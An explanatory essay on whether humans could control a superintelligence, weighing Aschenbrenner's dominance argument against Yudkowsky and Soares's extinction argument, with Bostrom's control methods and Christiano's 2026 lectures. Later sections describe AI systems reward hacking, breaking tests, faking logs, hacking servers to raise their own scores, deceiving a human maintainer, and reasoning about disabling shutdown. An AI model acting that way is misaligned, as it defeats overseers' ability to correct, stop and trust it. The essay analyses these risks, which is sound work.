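# Dominance or extinction: can humans control a superintelligence, and what would that mean for whoever builds it first?

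## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Superintelligence, or ASI, is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. Many AI researchers and company heads think somebody may build it within years. Most of them agree that it would be overwhelmingly powerful but disagree about who, if anyone, would control it. One side expects that whichever company or state builds it first will keep it under control and so gain power over everyone else. The other expects humans to lose control of it and then die out or permanently lose their say over what happens to them.

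Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects dominance. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he writes that "whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage" and concludes that the United States must win. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect extinction, and titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their claim is about what would happen if superintelligence were built, and it depends less on superintelligence being near than readers might assume. Adler notes in a review of the book that they commit to no date or technical route, and treat both as "hard calls".

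### Control and how people might lose it

Control means the lasting ability of identifiable people to direct, correct or stop an AI system. A system that obeys during testing but resists once it is strong enough was never under control in this sense. People may have control because the system shares their aims, as when an employer gives a loyal deputy the keys, or because they can constrain it whatever its aims are, as in a prison.

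Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or operators intend. It is the usual route to control by shared aims, but alignment and control can each exist without the other. People could control an unaligned system for as long as they could keep it confined. And a system that faithfully pursued its makers' original intentions might prevent anyone from changing them later, so it would be aligned with its makers but outside their control.

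Loss of control is a state in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. It may happen through a takeover, in which AI systems seize the power to decide what happens despite human resistance. It may also happen without an attack, if organisations hand over decisions one at a time because AI systems are faster and cheaper and competitors are doing the same. Eventually, nobody might be able to switch the systems off without wrecking whatever depends on them.

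### Good's proviso

The worry goes back to the first years of electronic computing. In 1951 Alan Turing considered keeping thinking machines "in a subservient position", for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He thought that people would feel humbled even so. In a bleaker passage from the same year, he wrote that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

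The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing at Bletchley Park during the war, developed the worry into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

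Writers who quote the argument often drop that last clause, as Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. People who expect dominance and people who expect extinction can both accept everything Good wrote before it. They disagree about whether the proviso holds, and so about whether the machine's owner would own the source of all later inventions or nobody would. The proviso is also odd, because Good expected the machine itself to explain how to control it, and people could only rely on that explanation if the machine were already docile.

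Good later changed his mind. In a 1998 biographical note for an IEEE Computer Society award, he wrote that he suspected the word "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. Barrat got a copy of the note from Good's longtime assistant after Good died.

### Bostrom's two problems

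Much of the vocabulary now used in both branches of the argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". In one chapter, he considers whether the leading project would gain a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world. In later chapters, he considers whether doom is the default outcome and what the superintelligence's makers could do to prevent it.

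Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". A participant in Katja Grace's online reading group on the book cites this wording in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that what counts as such an advantage depends on the era, since a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

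The reading group tried the definition on historical cases and found them hard to judge. Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire with a few hundred Spaniards, but epidemics and local rebels helped them. One participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world in the first year of the atomic bomb by attacking Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing, and would probably not have collapsed after losing a few more cities. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if it became a thousand times more productive. He agreed that a very fast jump in capability could be decisive, especially if it surprised everyone, but without such a jump he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

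A party with a decisive strategic advantage could decline to use it. If it used the advantage and made its position permanent, it would create a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone adopted and enforced on one another. Bostrom thought the right kind of singleton could end arms races and solve other coordination problems that separate states cannot. But if a singleton went bad, no neighbour would be left to overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees, and surveillance technology might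 make it stable forever.

A singleton could also be a machine. John Danaher, explaining Bostrom's book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), writes that once an AI becomes superintelligent, it might have the decisive strategic advantage over all humans. Its makers would therefore need to have their means of control in place before that point. Otherwise, the AI would be able to dominate a government with the same kind of advantage that the government could use against its rivals.

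Bostrom calls the task of preventing this the control problem, and he divides it in two. A sponsor has to get its developers to carry out its wishes, which is a familiar difficulty with any employee. The developers then have to get the AI to carry out theirs, which is new. For this new difficulty he considers both constraint and shared aims. *Superintelligence 13*, another instalment of the reading group, lists his main methods of constraint:

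- Boxing: the developers minimise the AI's contact with the outside world, though it needs some contact to be of any use.
- Incentives: they arrange rewards and penalties so that cooperating is in the AI's interest.
- Stunting: they limit its abilities or its information, at the risk that it is either still dangerous or no longer useful.
- Tripwires: they test it without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses a set line.

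To give an AI acceptable aims, developers could write the aims down directly, as in Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, or limit the AI's ambitions to a small part of the world. They could also specify a procedure by which the AI works out what people value, or start from a mind whose motives are already decent and make it more intelligent. *Superintelligence 13* also raises the strategic objection that relying on constraint may only delay the problem, because a developer who keeps a powerful system confined can be overtaken by a less careful developer who does not.

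If every method fails, humans might die out or might survive without power. Disempowerment means that humans survive but no longer decide what happens to them. Permanent loss of control is enough for disempowerment, but extinction also requires that something kill everyone. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, as *Superintelligence 8* summarises it, the AI may kill humans at the outset to remove opposition. It might also kill them as a side effect of taking the land and energy they need to live. Humans could also go extinct without the AI winning, since an attack could destroy both and leave neither dominant.

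### Three doctrines

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. Under the dominance doctrine, the first actor to develop sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over all others. Under the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of superintelligence and dies out or is permanently disempowered. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over many or most human tasks without overturning the economic and political order. Separate states continue to exist, and humans still take part in the economy, if only as consumers and owners of capital.

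They read what experts have said and written, emphasizing primary sources, and grouped the statements by what they predict. They give no rule for choosing the statements and don't count the experts in each group, so the taxonomy maps the arguments but doesn't show how popular they are. The authors also have a stake in the matter. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, in the version published in the IASEAI conference proceedings (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), lists Alex Amadori and Andrea Miotti at ControlAI, which campaigns for restrictions on superintelligence, and Eva Behrens and Gabriel Alfour at Conjecture, an AI company. The 2025 text ends by calling for urgent international coordination. Readers can check the quotations behind each placement, but the authors chose which ones to include.

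They concede that the boundaries between the groups are porous and that many experts hedge. Their footnotes show this, sometimes more clearly than the main text does, and the taxonomy works better for sorting claims than people. They name Aschenbrenner as someone who fits cleanly into one group, then quote his warning that superintelligent systems might "conspire to cut out the humans" if alignment fails. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, appears in all three groups. He has written about turning a temporary lead in AI into a durable advantage, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 percent (misuse and conflict included), and has published an essay on economic and scientific progress that they classify under replacement.

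The most useful claim from Amadori and colleagues is that virtually everyone who thinks superintelligence is feasible in the near term, whether they expect dominance or extinction, agrees that humans could not keep control of it if they built it before solving alignment. This is their own impression rather than a survey result. If it is roughly right, few people in either camp would rely on constraint alone, and the disagreement narrows to whether alignment will be solved in time.

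### The questions that separate the views

The views come apart at five questions, which the table sets against the three doctrines.

| Question | Dominance | Extinction | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does superintelligence arrive soon? | Yes | Usually yes | Usually no |
| Does a lead in AI grow? | Yes, once AI does the AI research | Often yes, but the view can do without it | Not beyond reach |
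| Can the leader use its lead against rivals? | Yes, decisively | The view can do without it | Not decisively |
| Does control hold? | Yes | No | Seldom the deciding issue |
| How good or bad is the result? | It depends on who wins | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Growth, with disruption and perhaps great inequality |

The dominance view requires a yes to each of the first four questions. Suppose, for illustration, that each yes has a 70 percent chance, given that the earlier answers are also yes. The chance of all four is then 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. The extinction view depends on fewer conditions, since control can fail whether or not anyone is ahead, though each condition may be less likely to hold. The answers also affect one another. Some people who expect extinction agree that states will race for a decisive lead, and see the race as one reason control will fail, because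 competitors cut corners on safety.

Evidence about when superintelligence might arrive is changing quickly. In 2025 Amadori and colleagues cited tests by METR, a research organisation, showing that the length of task AI systems can complete by themselves was doubling every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. By May 2026 METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning that it completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

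How good a controlled victory would be depends on who controls the superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues point out that a state that won the race might not stay stable afterwards, and that a democracy would be the least likely to. An engineer or an intruder could plant a backdoor in the system, and whoever commanded a superintelligence could use it to subvert the army and the government in what they call a "snap coup". This is Bostrom's problem of the sponsor and its developers with much higher stakes, since even a perfectly obedient system could be commanded by people who answer to nobody.

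## The case that the first to build superintelligence will dominate

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, from June 2024, is still the fullest statement of the dominance view. He had worked on OpenAI's team studying how to align superintelligence. After the company fired him, he founded an investment fund for artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that does most cognitive work about as well as human experts). He launched it alongside the essays, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis. He therefore stood to gain if investors came to expect AGI soon, but he explains his reasoning, and readers can check much of it.

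He argues that AI systems would take over AI research, and that the first project to reach this point would turn a lead of months into AI that is different in kind from anything its rivals have. It would use that AI to make weapons, defences and factories. Its rivals would then either accept its terms or lose the ability to refuse them.

### How months could become decisive

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, an earlier chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner argues that AI companies would need to automate only AI research. That job needs no robots or laboratories, because a researcher reads papers, has ideas, runs experiments on a computer and interprets the results.

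He then estimates how many automated researchers a company could run. He expects companies to own tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's A100 by 2027. At 2024 prices, an hour on one such chip cost about a dollar, and a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a leading model. Thirty million chips would therefore produce about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at roughly 100 tokens a minute, that is as much thinking as 170 million people do in an hour. Aschenbrenner settles on perhaps 100 million automated researchers, with some chips reserved for experiments. When he wrote, a leading company employed a few hundred human researchers.

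He expects research to go about ten times faster. This is much less than the increase in researchers, mainly because they would all have to share the same chips for their experiments, which he calls probably the most important bottleneck. Researchers had been making AI algorithms roughly three times more efficient every year, so ten years of such progress in one year would multiply efficiency by 100,000. He compares this to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likens to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student.

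Another objection is that ideas get harder to find, so even a vast research staff might soon stall. Aschenbrenner answers with what he calls "napkin math". On the trend he uses, algorithms became about 100 times more efficient in four years, while the research effort at a leading company grew perhaps tenfold. Once AI does the research, a hundredfold gain in efficiency would allow about 100 times as much research. Since a tenfold increase was enough to keep progress going, progress could then sustain itself. This conclusion depends on his guess about how much research effort had grown, and he admits that the figure is unclear if the quality of the researchers is counted too.

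Suppose two projects automate their research six months apart, and each then moves ten times faster. By the time the follower automates, the leader has made progress that would once have taken five years. The follower may still be only six months behind, but its systems could be about as capable as people when the leader's are far more capable. Anthropic made a commercial version of this claim to investors. In a pitch deck that Amadori and colleagues quote from TechCrunch, it predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would "be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

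Theft could erase the leader's advantage, which worries Aschenbrenner a great deal. He thought security at American AI companies was so weak that China could steal their main algorithmic discoveries, or even the weights, the learned numbers that make up a finished model. A country that stole an automated researcher could start its own intelligence explosion. His argument that a small lead is decisive therefore holds only if the leader can prevent such theft, and in 2024 he did not think American companies could.

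### What the leader would do with its lead

Aschenbrenner's military argument relies most on a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology and beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because a billion automated scientists and engineers could make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

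He expects industry to follow. Automated researchers would solve the remaining software problems in robotics, and robots would then build factories that build more robots. He considers economic growth of 30 percent a year or more possible, compared with a couple of percent today. The leader could produce billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors, and design better ones.

In his view, nuclear weapons would not save the loser, because the leader could destroy or block them before their owner used them. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers that are now safe because they are hidden. Small drones could slip across the border to sabotage the weapons and cut them off from their commanders. Factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that survived. The political scientist James Fearon, among others, doubts that even superintelligence could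 defeat the countermeasures available to a nuclear state.

Situational Awareness makes a slower and a faster version of this argument. In the slower version, the leader has a couple of years to develop new weapons and build them in bulk. The Gulf War gives this some support because it shows what happens to an outclassed army, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war doesn't show whether better technology can overcome a nuclear deterrent. In the faster version, a lead of months is enough because the first superintelligent systems could win almost by themselves. They might shut down an enemy's forces by hacking them, threaten every opposing leader with assassination by drone, or design biological weapons that spare one side's population. No war offers a precedent for this, and Aschenbrenner says only that it is "perhaps" possible.

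### The offer to the loser

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to make a deal with China rather than conquer it. Once it is clear that America will win decisively, it would offer not to interfere in the affairs of China and other adversaries, and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them. In return, they would accept limits on who may build it and rules on safety. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, under which states that gave up the bomb got help with civilian nuclear technology and American military power backed the arrangement.

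He dismisses the idea of a treaty before that point as "fanciful". The United States and the Soviet Union could agree in the 1980s to cut their arsenals because each would still have thousands of weapons, and either would gain little by secretly building a few more. But if a few months of secret AI research could give one side dominance, each would expect the other to cheat.

The same reasoning is a problem for his deal. China would have to realise that it was going to lose only once it could no longer do anything about it. If it realised this sooner, it might attack American data centres, and Aschenbrenner writes that the incentives to strike first will at first be "tremendous". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that he seems to assume America could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and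 could then intimidate or disarm China at an acceptable cost. If America could disarm China at will, it could also break its promise of non-interference, and Aschenbrenner does not explain what would make it keep that promise.

Dario Amodei made a milder version of the case in two essays, both of which Amadori and colleagues quote. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he hoped that democracies would become strong enough to avoid being "undermined, conquered, or sabotaged by autocracies", and might turn their superiority in AI into a lasting advantage. At best, he thought, this could bring an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently on top. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he wrote that AI companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail". By September 2026 he was asking his own industry to slow down. In these essays,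 the winner is a group of countries, and he is less certain than Aschenbrenner that a lead would last, but he shares the view that whoever is ahead at the right moment may stay ahead.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, draw on both men for a scenario that they call the US National Project, and list what it would have to get right:

- keep its lead over other countries
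- keep advanced AI away from terrorists
- avoid a war
- get past any limits of hardware or software
- avoid building misaligned systems that escape control
- convert its lead in AI into a decisive advantage over everyone else
- stop anyone inside the country from using the project to seize power.

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want a worldwide halt instead, so they have no reason to make the project look easy. They also warn that the accounts they read were often vague and that they may have misread them. Still, Aschenbrenner raises nearly every item on their list himself.

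### What American officials mean by winning

Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence would become America's "most important national defense project", a line Axios highlighted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). American officials have since talked about AI in similar terms, but few have clearly committed to his theory.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, came closest in November 2024, when it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). The commission named the technology it wanted to race for, but AGI falls short of superintelligence, and Congress does not have to follow the recommendation.

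The White House has mostly described a broader kind of leadership. In July 2025 it published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which has more than 90 measures. David Sacks, who coordinated the plan, argued that America must win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams, a progressive news site. In November 2025 Trump signed the Genesis Mission order, which the same piece summarises as saying that America is in a race for global technological dominance and faces a task as urgent and ambitious as the Manhattan Project. Governments talk about semiconductors and aircraft in similar terms. A country can lose that kind of leadership and regain it, whereas rivals could not catch up with a country that had a decisive strategic advantage.

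On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published his call for a slowdown, a reporter at a golf tournament in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face stricter rules. Trump replied that America was ahead of China and should stay there. He added, "Whoever wins AI wins," but did not say what the winner would gain.

The government's actions fit the ordinary meaning better. The government has loosened chip export controls several times, and now lets Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. A government that expected a few months' lead to decide the next century would be unlikely to sell its rival chips that could help it catch up. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach likewise finds that commercial deals and looser export controls differ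 from the security response Aschenbrenner expected. He thinks Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts have been more accurate about computing and energy than about politics.

Outside government, too, people who want America to lead mean different things by it. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by the Marine Corps University, is about superintelligence in the full sense. It calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" so that the "Free World" can win the race to AGI and avert the existential risks that any winner would still face. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Segal treats superintelligence as possible but "not a given". He recommends good relations between government and AI companies and rules that support innovation, which are sensible whether or not superintelligence arrives.

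### What the view assumes about control

A lead in superintelligence is worth having only if the leader can control what it builds. Aschenbrenner writes in his chapter *Superalignment*, "Reliably controlling AI systems much smarter than we are is an unsolved technical problem." OpenAI admitted in 2023 that it had no solution for steering a superintelligence or stopping it from going rogue, and set a goal of solving the main technical problems within four years.

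Developers train AI systems partly by having people rate what the systems do, then reinforcing the behaviour those people approve of. This works while the raters can tell good work from bad. If a system writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has just invented, a rater cannot tell whether the code hides a security hole, and so cannot penalise the system for it. Aschenbrenner compares such raters to "first graders trying to supervise people with multiple doctorates".

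His plan has two stages. Developers would first align systems that are only somewhat better than people. For example, they could use AI assistants to help human raters find mistakes, and they could read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Once they trusted those systems, they would set millions of copies to work on aligning the next generation, and so on up to superintelligence. Meanwhile, they would keep the most capable systems on computers cut off from the internet, with other AI systems monitoring them, so that a mistake would not necessarily be catastrophic.

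He is optimistic about the first stage and much less so about the second. The systems at the end of an intelligence explosion might have designs that no person understood, and might no longer reason in words that people could read. Developers would have to trust many of the systems' claims without being able to check them, after a year that had left them hardly any time to think. He writes that "We're counting way too much on luck here" and calls muddling through "in some sense a terrible plan" that may be the only one available.

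He wants to race anyway because a less careful rival might otherwise build superintelligence first. If China stole an automated researcher and took fewer precautions, it could pass the United States during the intelligence explosion, and the world would then depend on how well China had solved alignment. A long lead would give the careful side time for safety work. A developer two years ahead could pause for six months to make sure its systems were safe and still lead by eighteen months, but a developer only two months ahead would end up four months behind, so it would probably not pause.

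This is a serious argument, and people can accept it without thinking that alignment is easy. But it depends on the leader using its lead for safety. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that no AI company had shown much willingness to make costly sacrifices for safety, and Rendall and colleagues add that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. The argument also depends on there being a rival who will press on even if America holds back.

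### Whether China is racing

Aschenbrenner's case for fearing China is mostly about what China could do. It could make chips about as advanced as the A100, and Huawei's chips cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. In the previous decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, so it might build the largest data centres faster. It could also steal the algorithms. He says much less about whether China's leaders were trying to build superintelligence. He writes about what will happen "if and when" the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", which implies that in 2024 it had not.

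Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls it plausible that AI will at some point let a leader consolidate its advantage indefinitely.

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues largely agreed with him. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they say China is not obviously talking or acting as if it wants to beat America to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". They point out that much of the lobbying for a race comes from American technology companies, which know more about AI than the officials they lobby and gain from favourable policies. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote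 in August 2026 in favour of measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

Some evidence suggests otherwise. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI his company's primary objective, and Amadori and colleagues count Alibaba among the firms that openly aim for superintelligence. NBC News reported in October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite that report as a contrast to their own reading. A Chinese company's ambitions also matter to the state in a way that an American company's might not. Segal writes that the Communist Party sets long-term strategy and steers private firms toward the government's goals, and that China has a programme for moving civilian technology into its armed forces.

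Segal gives China about 15 percent of the world's performance in large AI computing clusters in May 2025, against about 75 percent for the United States. This gap is weak evidence of China's intentions, because China might not be trying very hard, or it might be trying while American export controls hold it back. Public statements are weak evidence too, since a government that expected a few months' lead to be decisive would have good reason to keep quiet about its plans. On balance, the evidence shows that Chinese companies want to build very powerful AI, but not that China's leaders share Aschenbrenner's view of what the first to build it would gain.

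That could change. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold. Aschenbrenner also expected China to start racing, but he thought progress in AI itself would persuade its leaders.

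## The case that humans will lose control and may die out

People who expect extinction think it hardly matters whether China is racing, because the winner would die along with everyone else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. They think a safe superintelligence may be possible in principle, but that nobody now knows how to build one and a failed attempt would leave no one alive to learn from it.

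They argue, roughly, that developers cannot choose what the AI systems they train end up aiming at. Whatever its aims, they say, a capable system will achieve more of them if people cannot interfere. They conclude that once a system is capable enough, it can stop people from interfering, and people cannot undo that afterwards.

### Training selects behaviour and leaves aims open

Ordinary software consists of instructions that somebody wrote, so when it misbehaves a programmer can look for the faulty line. A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which nobody wrote. Developers start with random weights and let the model produce an output. They calculate how each weight would have to change for the output to score slightly better, change all the weights a little in that direction, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Engineers understand this procedure, called gradient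 descent, well, but they can print out every weight in a finished model and still not know why it gave a particular answer. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them.

Gradient descent adjusts a model based only on what the model does. Suppose one model aims to help its users, and another aims to get high ratings and has learned that helpful answers get them. As long as helping is the best way to get a high rating, both models give the same answers, and training does not favor either. Their answers start to differ when the second model finds an easier way to get the rating. A model can have an aim without having feelings. A chess program aims to win in that it keeps finding moves that lead to winning, whatever its opponent does.

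Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to human evolution. Natural selection favoured a taste for sugar and an interest in sex because both led our ancestors to leave more descendants. People still have those tastes, but artificially sweetened soda and contraception now let them satisfy the tastes in ways that have nothing to do with leaving descendants. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to depart from its makers' intentions in a similar way, and to satisfy its own odd tastes in ways that have no place for people.

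The comparison between evolution and AI training is looser than its proponents make it sound. Evolution had no foresight, whereas developers choose the training material, look at the results and try again when they dislike them. That gives developers a better chance than evolution had of shaping a system's aims, but they still have to judge those aims by the system's behaviour.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, shares the worry but is less certain of the outcome. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes him as saying that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. He told the same audience that for most of his career he had assumed more intelligent neural networks would be good for people.

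### Why almost any aim gives a reason to resist

Very different final aims make the same intermediate aims useful, including resources, self-preservation and freedom from correction. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. For example, a system built to prove theorems and a system built to run a port would both do better with more computers and more money. Both would fail if somebody switched them off, and both would do worse, by the standards of their present aims, if somebody gave them different ones. This is true even if the system doesn't fear death or enjoy power.

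As a made-up example, suppose a system has a 90 percent chance of achieving its aim if people leave it running, but there is a 20 percent chance that they will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is then 72 percent. It could try to disable the switch, but if people caught it trying, they would certainly shut it down. Trying improves its chance of success only if the risk of being caught is below 20 percent. A weak system that would probably be caught therefore does better by cooperating, even if it has the same aim as a stronger system that does better by resisting. This makes years of good behaviour from weak systems poor evidence of how strong ones will behave.

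This argument applies to systems that plan ahead and have goals beyond their current task. A system that aimed only to finish its current answer would gain little from controlling a power station. People who hold the extinction view reply that companies are building systems to carry out long, difficult projects, because customers will pay the most for those.

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, thinks a different design could remove the incentive. In an interview in ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, he recommends building machines that are never completely sure what their goal is and that put the interests of all humanity ahead of a single user's. Such a machine would have some reason to accept correction, because it could learn something about its goal from the correction. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, would rather not give AI goals at all. In *Superintelligent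 Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not act on aims of its own. Both accept that the present approach is dangerous, but they are more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that developers could replace it in time.

### The contest and the single try

Yudkowsky and Soares decline to predict exactly how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, and justify this by comparing it to chess. An amateur playing the best chess program can be sure of losing but can't say which moves will beat them, because predicting those moves would require playing as well as the program.

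The chess analogy is a fair answer to the demand for details, but chess players start with equal forces, whereas humans would start with nearly all the money, land and weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system connected to the internet could earn or steal money and persuade or pay people to act for it. Hinton makes a more modest version of the point, saying, as Field reports, that there are few cases in nature in which the less intelligent side is in control.

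The claim that there is only one try rests on the difference between a system that could not overpower people and one that could. Yudkowsky and Soares call these conditions "before" and "after". All the testing has to happen before, when failures are survivable, but the methods have to work after, when the system has options it never had during the tests and may benefit from resisting for the first time. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe for years on the ground, but nobody can fix a valve that freezes on the way to Mars.

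Engineers sometimes land a space probe on the first attempt, mostly because they know the physics and have learned from losing earlier probes. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers have no comparable theory and could not survive the failures they would need to learn from.

In *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first attempt that matters, but disagreed that they can learn little from experiments and failures before then. If weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones would, developers can study the problem many times before it can kill them. Earlier practice helps much less if strong systems fail in new ways or weaker ones hide their failures. Much of the disagreement between people who think extinction is nearly certain and people who think it is only quite likely is about how much developers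 can learn from weaker systems.

### Christiano's lectures: systems that learn to chase scores

Christiano has since become more alarmed. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training on people's ratings that made ChatGPT possible. He later ran AI safety at the US government's main AI agency and now heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. On 9–11 November 2026 he gave three public lectures in Toronto on alignment, oversight and coordination (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, 2026).

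Christiano, speaking for himself rather than for OpenAI, began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals would control what happens on Earth, as humans do today. In his scenario, anyone who tried to stop them, including the American president, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

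His explanation, set out in the earlier talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023), starts with how developers score AI systems. When people understand a job, they can judge how an AI system goes about it. As the work gets harder to follow, they increasingly let the system act, measure the result and train it to repeat whatever scored well. Sometimes the easiest way for the system to score well is to tamper with the measurement, which researchers call reward hacking. Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026) compares it to a pupil who gets hold of the test answers instead of learning the material.

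In the 2023 talk, Christiano arranged the possibilities by how far a system might go:

- It flatters or deceives the person rating it.
- It writes code that breaks the tests meant to check the code.
- It creates false logs to hide its errors.
- It compromises a server so that investigators cannot find out what happened.
- Together with other AI systems, it disempowers humanity, so that nobody can ever go back and lower the score.

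Christiano didn't expect developers to see systems climb steadily through this list. If people eventually catch a trick and give it a low score, the trick was a mistake by the measure used to train the system. Only the last item is safe from later correction. But punishing these mistakes could teach the system either not to cheat at all or just not to cheat where people are likely to notice. Both would avoid the penalty, and Christiano said it was "very unclear" which of them gradient descent would produce.

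At the time he called this only plausible, and said that if the problem was real, clear experimental evidence would probably appear before the disaster. In 2026 he thinks that evidence has appeared. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the recordings, summarises him as saying that AI models increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get high scores, and that penalties sometimes just make them cheat more cleverly.

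Christiano's main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and code. According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), he said the agents had learned that cheating was the quickest way to finish their tasks and that they would lose marks if the evaluators found out. They attacked the site to learn more about how OpenAI was scoring them. In less than a week they controlled parts of OpenAI's internal systems and were giving themselves high scores.

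By Wiblin's summary, Christiano thinks this followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Field reports Christiano's account of a smaller case in which an agent did treat humans as an obstacle. During an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, one of Anthropic's Claude agents posted malicious code and then "ran into humans as an obstacle". It invented a second user to help persuade the human maintainer that its request was reasonable.

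He then asks what the same failure would look like with the AI systems of 2028. More capable systems might see human interference as the biggest threat to their scores. They would do better if people were distracted, or if someone had already tampered with whatever people use to check them. According to El Diario de Sonora, he thinks the systems could take control of one company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies, with each gain making the next easier.

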